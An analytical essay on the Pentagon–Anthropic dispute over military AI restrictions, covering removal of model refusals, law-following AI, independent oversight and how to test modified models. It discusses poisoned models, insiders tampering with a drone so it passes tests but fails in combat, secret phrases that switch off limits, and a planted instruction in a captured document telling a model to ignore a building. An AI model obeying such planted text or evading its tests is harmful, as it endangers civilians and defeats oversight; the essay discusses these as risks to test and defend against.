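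SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes two examples Michael gave in a March podcast. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell what to shoot at. In the other, a laser protects sleeping soldiers by shooting down drones autonomously. Michael says that Anthropic offered an exception for each case, and that he refused because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. His objection is a good argument against case-by-case exceptions, but it does not rule out a general exception for, say, all missile defence.

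Amodei's main reply is that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the field had run into either of its limits. But Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it may know little about this. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quotes one source who doubted that the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use, and cites another who said it could. The Pentagon is better placed to know, but it does not appear to have published any case in which a refusal endangered an operation. The danger is plausible, since public models refuse many military questions, but nobody has compared it with the harm from wrong answers that a more compliant model would give.

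Michael also worries that a supplier could switch a model off, or that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misleads its users. Almost everyone agrees that this is a weakness, but removing restrictions does not fix it. A supplier can still switch off an unrestricted model that runs in its cloud. Running the model on the Pentagon's own computers would prevent that, even with all its refusals intact.

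Michael's other remedy, using several suppliers on the same terms, fits the problem better. Toh and Mullins go further, because they see AI as the latest stage in decades of military outsourcing. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, for example, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, especially the data behind them, while still buying commercial technology where that makes sense. This would reduce a supplier's leverage regardless of its usage policy.

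### Rivals and the law of war

The White House asserts in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is true and limits slow a military down, a country that keeps them may lose to one that does not. The memorandum offers no evidence that competitors behave this way, but Amodei told CBS that the United States may eventually need fully autonomous weapons because its adversaries will have them. He says Anthropic offered to help build prototypes in a controlled setting, but that the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

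The argument about catching up with China is much weaker for surveillance, since watching Americans doesn't help the US catch up. Even for weapons, the argument assumes that the unrestricted system works. If a rival rushes out a drone that can't tell its own soldiers from the enemy's, it hasn't gained an advantage that the US needs to match.

Finally, the Pentagon argues that the law already forbids what critics fear, so a supplier's limits add nothing. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. Michael told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military."

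If that were the whole story, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's limits without giving up anything but its principles. But about a week after Parnell's statement, Michael described his autonomous laser. Either the laser would have broken the limit or the two sides had never agreed on what the limit covered.

The law of war requires anyone who uses the model in an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, keep the expected civilian harm proportionate and take feasible precautions. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an autonomous system may act where communications are cut, or faster than a commander can intervene. The commander then has to meet these legal duties before the system is switched on, which requires knowing how it will behave.

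### Gaps in the law

Amodei's first argument against removing restrictions is that some lawful uses defeat the purpose of the law. An "any lawful use" clause permits these uses, so removing the supplier's limit removes the only barrier to them. His example is that the government can buy bulk data on Americans' locations, personal details and political affiliations from private firms and have AI assemble it into profiles. He told CBS that this "actually isn't illegal" and "was just never useful before the era of AI."

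*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also argues, more generally, that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a model could use a file of phone locations to follow everyone in it, while a clerk could follow only a few people.

Parnell's and Amodei's statements about the law may be compatible. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei was describing the analysis of legally purchased data, which the Pentagon may not count as surveillance. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people".

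The government can reply that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and Amodei agrees. It can also argue that Congress may have chosen to allow what he calls a gap. But the Pentagon has not strictly left such limits to Congress. It later accepted OpenAI's ban on deliberate tracking with purchased data, which seems to go beyond existing law.

The executive branch could also set more limits of its own. A Biden-era framework prohibited certain uses of AI in national security and required extra scrutiny for others. NSPM-11 replaced the underlying policy and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, but it did not include a comparable framework, an omission EPIC criticizes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

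### Unreliable models

A narrower argument is that developers should withhold their models from tasks that need more reliability than current models have, because developers know their own models' weaknesses best. In February Amodei called AI systems "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which might shoot civilians or friendly troops.

Very rare failures matter when a system acts often. One of Axios' sources asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be too dangerous to accept. If each use carries that chance independently, the probability of at least one failure in a million uses is

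$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

or 63%. Axios gives the case of a weapon that can stop a drone swarm almost instantly but might also fire on a civilian flight.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on what the swarm would do if nothing stopped it, which the military can judge better than a software company. Michael says the Pentagon is developing procedures that allow more autonomy where the risk is lower, such as for an interceptor in space, where there are few bystanders. This is sensible, and it means the Pentagon accepts that some uses need limits. But the military cannot weigh the risk without a failure rate, and neither side has published one.

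Models have also improved since February, though Vals AI's November experiment suggests that Amodei's concern is still partly justified. Each new model would need a fresh test, and a permanent ban in a contract can easily outlast the weakness that justified it. The argument also supports keeping a model out of certain jobs, but not keeping refusals in a model that summarises reports.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

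A model with its restrictions removed will help anyone who has access to it, which may include thieves or disloyal insiders. Critics of removal conclude that refusals should stay as a safeguard. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an extreme case in which someone who controls an advanced AI system closely tied to the armed forces uses it to carry out a coup. This could happen, for instance, if the system follows illegal instructions.

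How much refusals help depends on the person's access to the model. Someone who steals the weights can edit the refusals out, as FitzGerald and colleagues did with their own model, so safety training gives little protection against a competent thief. An insider with only a login cannot do this. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to use purchased phone records to find where a former partner now lives. A model with its safety training might refuse, but a modified one would probably answer, and the abuse would be discovered only if somebody read the logs.

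An engineer who works on the model could do more damage. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders already know a developer's systems and the gaps in its monitoring, and that severe penalties only partly deter them. It also warns that a hostile state could tamper with an autonomous drone so that it passes its tests but fails to engage that state's forces. A model's refusals would not prevent this, and removing them could make such tampering easier if more people had to work on the weights. But *AI Integrity* singles out executives at AI companies for scrutiny, which supports Michael's fear of a poisoned model as much as it supports the critics.

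Supporters of removal can answer that armies already give dangerous equipment to people they cannot fully trust. A rifle can be fired at anyone, and armies control rifles through locked armouries, records and discipline. Restricted logins and regular log checks could control the use of a model in much the same way. But a capable model could give one disloyal officer the equivalent of a large staff, whereas a rifle arms only one person.

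Michael accepts that it matters who has access to a model. In June he said that AI companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His case for fewer restrictions covers only military use.

### The comparison with soldiers

An unlawful order usually needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival. If AI agents that never refuse take over soldiers' work, that check disappears. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents "AI henchmen", meaning systems that are loyal to the people they serve but have no built-in commitment to the law.

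A fictional scenario set in 2032 illustrates the danger of removing restrictions. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill the leading opponent. The agents find the candidate's travel plans, hack the campaign's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge, making it look like the work of foreign hackers. Human officers might have refused, if only because they feared prosecution, but a court cannot meaningfully punish software. Amodei similarly worries about "who can say no" when one person commands an army of 10 million drones.

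In practice, the human check is weaker than this argument makes it seem. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that US military law punishes disobedience to lawful orders but doesn't define an unlawful order or make obeying one a crime in itself. Soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". A soldier who obeys a patently illegal order can still face trial for the act itself, and under Army doctrine, soldiers should disobey unlawful orders. But those who refuse risk a military judge later deciding that the order was lawful. According to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), they may also consider only some of the legal limits on a government's use of force.

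US forces carried out at least 35 strikes in 2025 on boats that the government said were smuggling drugs, and Maurer reports that most expert commentators thought the strikes were illegal. One attack included a second strike on survivors. *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025) discusses why the military followed an order that legal analysts called clearly unlawful. Although people sometimes fail to refuse such orders, a leader who wants to seize power still has to worry about who will refuse. The leader would not have that worry with AI that obeyed every order.

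Most language models in military use today draft, summarise and rank, and people still carry out the orders. The human check on orders would therefore weaken gradually, as AI replaced the staff officers, analysts and operators who might have objected.

The comparison with soldiers also supports refusing far fewer requests than commercial models do now. A soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners but may explain how a detonator works. A model held to the same standard would answer nearly all the questions in the veterans' test, if they are as innocent as the EdgeRunner team says.

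### Whether a model can know enough

Suppose an officer asks a model to plan a strike on a truck. Whether the strike is legal depends on who is in the truck, how many civilians are nearby and what the commander expects to gain. The model has only the officer's description and any data it can access. An officer who wanted to commit a crime could falsely describe the driver as an enemy courier, or split the job into several requests that each look harmless.

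Soldiers can be fooled in the same way. Maurer gives the example of a drone operator whose order to fire on a boat comes through the proper chain of command, and who sees nothing obviously unlawful in it. But soldiers often know things the order leaves out, and Army doctrine tells them to ask for clarification or legal advice when they are unsure. Designers could also give a model someone to ask, but this would not help in Michael's 90-second missile engagement.

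A model might sometimes have information that a soldier lacks. With recent satellite images, it could in principle identify a supposed command post as a school. However, many of the models that Vals AI tested marked the school in Minab as a target, so having the right information is not enough if the model misinterprets it.

A model's refusals are most useful when the crime is clear from the order itself, as with an order to kill shipwrecked survivors, but they protect poorly against a commander who lies to the model.

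### Models that refuse only unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI to keep refusing illegal orders, as a soldier is expected to. Their law-following AI would do what its users ask but refuse to break a core set of laws, including parts of criminal and constitutional law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) builds this on the law of agency, under which a human agent has a duty to obey the law whatever the employer wants. Current law imposes duties only on persons, so O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them persons or giving them rights.

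O'Keefe and colleagues think that models can read the law as written, whereas earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. The evidence they had in 2025 was mixed. On one benchmark, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the right rule only 59.2% of the time. Newer models do much better, at least on multiple-choice questions about military law, so knowing the law is probably no longer the main obstacle.

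In principle, this design should suit the Pentagon because it allows every lawful use. But someone has to decide what the model treats as lawful, and the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. A model trained on the administration's view of the boat strikes would have helped plan them, while one trained on the view of most outside experts would have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require a model to reject a president's interpretation.

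If the supplier decides what the law allows, it in effect regains its veto. The model could instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about national security never reach a court. A single ruling could also change the behaviour of every copy of a model at once, giving whoever issued it enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges should settle such disputes first. A thousand copies of one model could also easily make the same mistake, which is unlikely among a thousand human soldiers because they judge separately.

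Someone must also be able to overrule a mistaken refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes a command structure in which the user can override the machine's objection. That prevents a mistaken refusal from causing deaths, but if the officer who gave an unlawful order can also override the refusal, the refusal is little more than a warning. Requiring a second officer to approve the override, and recording it, would preserve some protection against unlawful orders, but not if the officers conspired or the order came from the top of the chain of command.

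A law-following model would not satisfy Amodei either, because it would analyse purchased data on Americans as long as the law allowed it. It would also carry out lawful but unethical orders. Braver (2026) argues in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* that such orders put officers in a contradiction, because their professional code requires them both to obey and to refuse.

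In August 2025 more than forty scholars met to work on these problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the discussion without trying to state a consensus.

### Rules by task and outside verification

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute already accept different rules for different tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supports every lawful national security use except two, and Amodei estimated that the Pentagon could have 98% or 99% of the uses it wanted. Michael would base the degree of autonomy on the level of risk. One of Axios' sources thought the "all lawful use" demand hardly mattered on unclassified networks, where people mostly want help with presentation slides.

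Rules that vary by task would let a military remove the refusals that obstruct bomb disposal while keeping tighter control over targeting. But tasks can be hard to separate. An analyst may ask for a summary of enemy positions that another officer uses an hour later as a target list. Someone would have to decide which rules apply, quickly enough to be useful in a war.

Another compromise would let a military remove any restriction once an outside party had verified that the modified model was safe enough. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, propose something close to this for government AI agents. Congress would fund the agents only if they follow the law, and the government would have to prove that they do, using a specified test, before it used them. They do not say that an outsider must run the test. They are most concerned about domestic powers such as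 surveillance, policing and prisons, but the longer article also names the military as a possible application.

Delay is a serious objection, especially because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of public release. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that slower adoption may be the most significant problem with their proposal. Tests can also miss problems. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure that a model will obey the law when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase will switch off its limits. Verification would catch careless removals more reliably than deliberate sabotage.

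### Who decides, what is safe and who checks

These arguments combine three questions that have separate answers. The political question is who may decide what the military does with a model. The technical question is what the model can do safely. The third question is who checks that the military follows the rules and that the technical claims are true.

| | Who decides | How to establish what is safe | Who checks |
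|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | Congress, the president and government agencies | Military procedures based on risk | Mainly the military itself |
| Amodei | Congress eventually, the supplier until then | The supplier's knowledge of its model | Unsettled; wants a public debate |
| O’Keefe and colleagues | The law, with disputes over interpretation open | Proof that the model follows the law | A required test, with the tester unspecified |
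| Toh and Mullins | Government under democratic control | More expertise inside government | A government better able to oversee its suppliers |

Michael's answer to the first question is strong, but it does not settle the third. Even if an elected government has every right to set the rules, its officers may break them or its testers may overlook a fault. The argument from democracy therefore does not justify trusting the military to check itself. Amodei makes a similar leap when he defends Anthropic's temporary say over policy by citing its technical knowledge.

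One can therefore reject a supplier's veto and still want independent oversight. Michael objects that suppliers are unelected, might interrupt an operation, and could tamper with the model. These objections don't apply to a reviewer that Congress creates by law, that reports its findings to Congress, and that has no power to switch a model off or approve individual missions. It could examine how often a modified model fails and whether officers used it lawfully, while the government still chose the missions.

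A supplier is a poor substitute for a reviewer. It has a commercial interest in the contract, it may be unable to see how the military uses its model, and the military can replace it. Anthropic's two limits do not cover the models the Pentagon has since obtained from competitors, but a reviewer with its own legal mandate could examine those too.

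## Testing a modified model before it is used

When an armed force removes a model's refusals, its testers have to find out what else has changed and whether the modified model is good enough for a particular job. They also have to measure how often it makes serious mistakes, because a contract cannot establish that. The number of trials they need is partly a matter of calculation, and that many trials are hard to fit into the schedule of a department that wants new models in use within 30 days.

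One hypothetical example is a model that checks proposed targets against maps, records and recent images, and warns the planner if one may be a school, a hospital or another protected site. The public version refuses to handle target lists, so engineers have edited out its refusals.

### Designing the test

The testers start by writing down the task and the failures they will not accept. The worst failure is clearing a protected site for attack. Wrongly flagging a barracks as protected wastes time, as does a leftover refusal. The testers should count each type of error separately because one overall score can hide the errors that matter. If 2% of proposed targets are protected sites, a model that cleared all of those sites for attack could still be right 98% of the time.

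The definition of failure also determines which targets count as trials. The model can make the worst error only on a protected site, and 3,000 targets from such a campaign would include only about 60 of these. Testers therefore have to seek out protected sites, including some with misleading records. Outdated data that labelled the school in Minab a military facility reportedly led to the mistaken US strike there, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A model that repeated the old record would again clear the school for attack, so the test should show whether the model detects the record's age or a conflict with newer images.

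Testers then run the original and modified versions on the same cases, which makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose the original fails 20 of 1,000 cases and the modified version fails 30. If each version had been tested on its own random set of cases, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But if both versions fail the same 18 cases, their results differ on only 14, with the modified version alone failing 12 and the original alone failing two. If the edit had made no difference, each of those 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

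This comparison doesn't work for cases the original model refused, because it gave no answer to compare. Those are the cases the military most wants answered, so experts have to mark the modified model's answers directly.

The next tests use hostile inputs, such as a captured document with a planted instruction to ignore a certain building. A failure rate means little here because an enemy doesn't choose inputs at random. If one phrase in a million makes the model overlook a hospital, random trials will probably miss it, but an enemy who finds it can put it in every document. Testers learn more by measuring how long a skilled team needs to find an attack that works. If the team needs two days to fool the original and an hour to fool the modified version, the edit has made the model easier to attack in a way that ordinary trials may not show.

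Testers also need to test the operator together with the model. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", so much depends on whether the operator catches the model's mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and think articulate recommendations with precise coordinates make it worse. Testers can measure this bias by mixing known errors into the model's output and counting how many the operator catches.

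Editing a model could change how many errors get past planners even if its accuracy stayed the same. The edited models in Fafuła's stock-market experiment, for example, used fewer words expressing doubt. If both versions wrongly clear 2% of protected sites and planners catch 80% of the original's errors, 0.4% of protected sites are still wrongly cleared. If the modified version sounds more certain and planners catch only 60% of its errors, that rises to 0.8%.

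The planners should work at a realistic pace. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, though presumably many people shared the work. A planner who catches most errors when given an hour per target may catch far fewer at that speed.

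Someone has to set the pass mark and define what counts as a failure before testing begins, because a team that has already seen failures and has a deadline approaching can usually find a reason to exclude them. The team also has to retest after every update to the weights, filters or standing instructions, since any of these can change the model's answers.

### Three thousand trials in 30 days

Suppose the pass mark for clearing a protected site is less than one failure in 1,000 uses, and the testers want 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

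$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

So they need about 3,000 trials without a single failure, or 100 a day for 30 days. That is manageable for a text task, because a computer can run the prompts quickly and only judging the answers is slow. If an expert needs 20 minutes for each answer, judging 100 a day takes about 33 hours of work, or four or five people. A 30-day target therefore doesn't rule out a decent test of one task, provided the cases are ready when the model arrives.

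But even a good model can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A model that fails only once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than required, would still have about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer to good models but longer:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Trials a day over 30 days | Chance that a model failing 1 in 10,000 uses passes |
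|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 100 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 158 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 210 | 97% |

The testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. One failure in 3,000 trials shows only that the model fails less than about once in 630 uses. If they planned to allow no failures, saw one, and then carried on to 4,742 trials, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

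More often, engineers will want to fix the fault, and the repaired model is a new, untested version. If the failure comes on day 20 and the repair takes a night, the team has ten days left to run 3,000 new trials, or 300 a day. A new release from the supplier also means starting the trials again. OpenAI can change the filters around its military models the same day it notices a problem, so a strict tester might never finish 3,000 trials on one version of the system. Claude is much easier to test in this respect because it does not change after delivery.

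A practical compromise is to rerun a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions after each small update, and repeat the full count only after a large one. This gives weaker evidence but would probably catch an update that did obvious damage. The testers should keep some cases secret from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

The trials also have to be independent. A team might write 100 situations and have another model reword each one 30 times, giving 3,000 trials. If the tested model treats every wording of a situation alike, the team has in effect run only 100 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the model fails in fewer than about 3% of situations. The actual upper limit on the failure rate would lie between 3% and the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would support, depending on how much the wording matters.

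Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Kane and Chaudhry put the Iran campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If every target had been a protected site and each strike had depended on one check of this kind, about 13 sites would have been wrongly cleared at that rate. Not every real target is a protected site, so the actual number would be lower. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, or 1,000 a day for 30 days.

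### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The nearest thing to a public US standard for such a test is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials, for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most of the steps above have some counterpart in the directive:

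| Step | Requirement for weapons |
|---|---|
| Task and failures | AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses"; testers look for unanticipated behaviour |
| Comparison of versions | No explicit duty to compare, but changes must not degrade "critical safety features" |
| Hostile inputs | The weapon must work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures |
| Operator | Trained operators must readily understand the controls; some weapons need a demonstration before fielding |
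| Pass mark | "Sufficient confidence", with no number |
| Retesting | Further tests after changes to the software or the operating environment |

The lack of a numerical threshold is understandable, since one figure could hardly suit both a missile interceptor at sea and a drone over a city. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the Pentagon may have numbers it doesn't publish. But minimising failure, under the same directive, means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If no threshold is set before testing, an official could decide what is acceptable after seeing the results.

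Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The officials check the test plans before development and the test results before fielding, along with a legal review each time. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. It isn't clear that removing refusals from a model inside the weapon would count as a substantial difference. EdgeRunner's edited model lost only 2% on military tasks, and an official who saw only that figure might well call the change insubstantial.

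Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended" to act autonomously. Several kinds of defensive weapon that an operator supervises are also exempt. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can act autonomously. Those weapons still need testing, but the three officials do not have to approve them.

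The target checker would probably fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. Most of what language models now do for armed forces is excluded for the same reason. Finding and ranking targets counts as a semi-autonomous function when a weapon does it, but the directive does not clearly cover separate software that does the same thing for a planner. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the Pentagon would have to test a modified model used in targeting much as it tests a drone.

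### The 30-day target and the waiver board

Hegseth made the January strategy's 30-day target a "primary procurement criterion", along with new benchmarks for "model objectivity", but did not include reliability. He also ordered monthly reports on deployment speed in seven priority projects, and measures of use and "mission impact" that will largely determine which AI efforts get money.

The 30 days start when a model is publicly released, not when testers receive it. If engineers need ten days to edit and package the model, testers have 20 days left and must run 150 trials a day to complete 3,000. The target would be easier to meet if suppliers gave testers access before release.

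Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. The Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is not a statute. The directive's own waiver, for urgent military need, is narrower. It lets the deputy secretary skip the senior review but does not mention the testing duties, so a weapon rushed into service would still need tests. The board's power has no such limit, but it is unclear how the board has used it on testing.

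The board also gives one official jobs that would be better separated. The under secretary for research and engineering, a post Michael holds, set up the board. Under the directive, the same official oversees standards for developmental testing and is one of the three who approve a weapon before development. Someone with those duties who is also responsible for removing delays has a reason to treat a slow test as a delay. The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into statute, according to NOTUS. The board could not then override those rules.

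### What NSPM-11 ordered

Trump's June memorandum is more supportive of testing than the January strategy. The White House requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to put "rigorous" testing in place. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but again gives no number. It also asks for plans for a national security AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

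Two of the memorandum's deadlines have passed. The update to Directive 3000.09 was due by September 3, and standard methods for testing national security AI were due by October 3. In March, before the update was ordered, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest, and Tan found the update still pending in late July. Neither the update nor the testing methods seem to have become public by early December, so it is unknown what, if anything, has changed. The methods may exist in classified form, because the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

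The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update would weaken the directive. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego asked Hegseth what would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive under President Joe Biden, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to put reliability first in its weapons. Soldiers do have good reason to reject weapons that fail, but that incentive is weaker for a model that misleads a planner without anyone noticing.

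Kane and Chaudhry support removing the old barriers, which they consider overdue, but argue that NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars without making any office responsible for it or directing any funding to it. This is only partly right. The memorandum directs the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to produce the testing methods, and it gives named officials 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI assurance. However, it doesn't specify who must test a particular model or who can stop a model that fails, and it provides no money.

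Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deployment mandate to NSPM-11, but that target comes from Hegseth's January strategy, and the memorandum's public text has no such deadline. They support their case for more testing with a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it is probably a poor guide to current models. Their stronger evidence is that the Pentagon expanded to eight suppliers on classified networks in May but, they say, has not increased its capacity to evaluate the models to match.

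There are many ideas about what the methods could contain. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, sets out a roadmap for testing whether models are reliable and governable. The Pentagon uses "governable" to describe a system that people can disengage or switch off if it misbehaves.

### Whether testing has to be slow

The best reply to all this is that people also die when testing is slow. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth comes close to saying so, calling barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". If a new model is better than the old one, soldiers use the worse model for as long as testing lasts.

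An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose the current model fails once in 200 uses, its replacement fails once in 1,000, and soldiers use the model 1,000 times a day. Keeping the current model in use during 30 days of testing then causes 120 failures that the new model would have avoided. But if the new model fails once in 50 uses, using it immediately causes 450 extra failures over those 30 days. Immediate use would lead to fewer failures on average as long as the chance of the new model being this bad was below about 21%.

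The chance may well be lower for a routine update to a familiar model. It is harder to be confident of that for a model whose safety training has just been removed, because few people have measured the side effects. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the bad model after 30 days.

Testing may also be slow partly because the Pentagon starts it late. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a December audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated small rounds, collect users' views throughout and use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product. The Pentagon had adopted some of these practices in its rules for software and urgent purchases, but had largely left them out of its rules for the two routes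 that account for most weapons spending.

GAO made 13 recommendations to involve testers earlier and make testing more iterative. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five, while the Navy rejected one that called for regular feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and the Pentagon did not expect to finish some of the changes until January 2028. The audit covers weapons in general, not AI, but it is evidence against treating testing simply as an obstacle, because GAO recommends testing sooner and more often to speed up slow programmes. The January strategy's preference for constant feedback from operators fits that advice fairly well.

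The other reply is that the military can test models in use. Hegseth wants to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years". A careful version of this would run the modified model alongside the old one on real cases, but show planners only the old one's answers. Nobody would be exposed to the modified model's mistakes, and testers could compare the two on thousands of cases. The military could then use the modified model for low-risk work first, and go back to the old one if it did badly.

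Directive 3000.09 already combines the two approaches for weapons, with testing in use supplementing the earlier tests. It requires tests before fielding, monitoring afterwards, and proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended. Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping tests may not speed up adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

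Testing a model in use reveals only the errors that someone notices. A clerk who asks for presentation slides can see the mistakes in them. But if a model used to check targets wrongly approves a strike on a school, the school looks like any other approved target until someone investigates the strike. A month of use without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the model checks targets correctly.

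AI systems also need monitoring after deployment. In October 2026, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* described a later GAO review, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although some of the projects were still at an early stage.

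## Checks inside the military and responsibility after harm

Besides testers, armed forces employ lawyers, AI-policy staff, civilian-harm specialists and inspectors general, whose job is partly to catch faulty or misused systems. Their work matters more when a military has removed a model's refusals, because the model will then carry out requests it would otherwise have refused. In the United States, most of these checks formally existed when the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, but some had lost most of their staff.

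### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they develop or acquire. Britain has ratified the protocol and the United States has not, but the Pentagon's own rules have required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Military lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

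These reviews cover the weapon in general, not each attack. Tomahawk missiles are lawful weapons, but a review establishing this can't protect a school when a target database lists it as part of a naval base.

A model that ranks targets may never be legally reviewed. Armed forces could review such software, since the phrase "means or method of warfare" in Article 36 is broad enough to include it, and the US Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber tools as well as weapons since at least 2011. But states have no settled practice of doing so. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether one took place.

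In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat the review when they alter how a weapon functions. If a model had refused to handle target lists, editing out its refusals would give it a job that no lawyer had reviewed. A military could argue that the edit leaves the model's function unchanged because the model answers the same questions, only more often, but that argument would be unconvincing in this case.

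### Rules for responsible AI

The Pentagon's AI policy covers more than weapons. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memorandum from the deputy defence secretary added six "tenets" of responsible AI, which cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. Under these tenets, project teams should set up oversight, write responsible-AI goals into a system's requirements, test the system and monitor it in use. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the chief digital and AI officer sets the policy and the military services and agencies carry it out.

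The tenets are not binding rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR.

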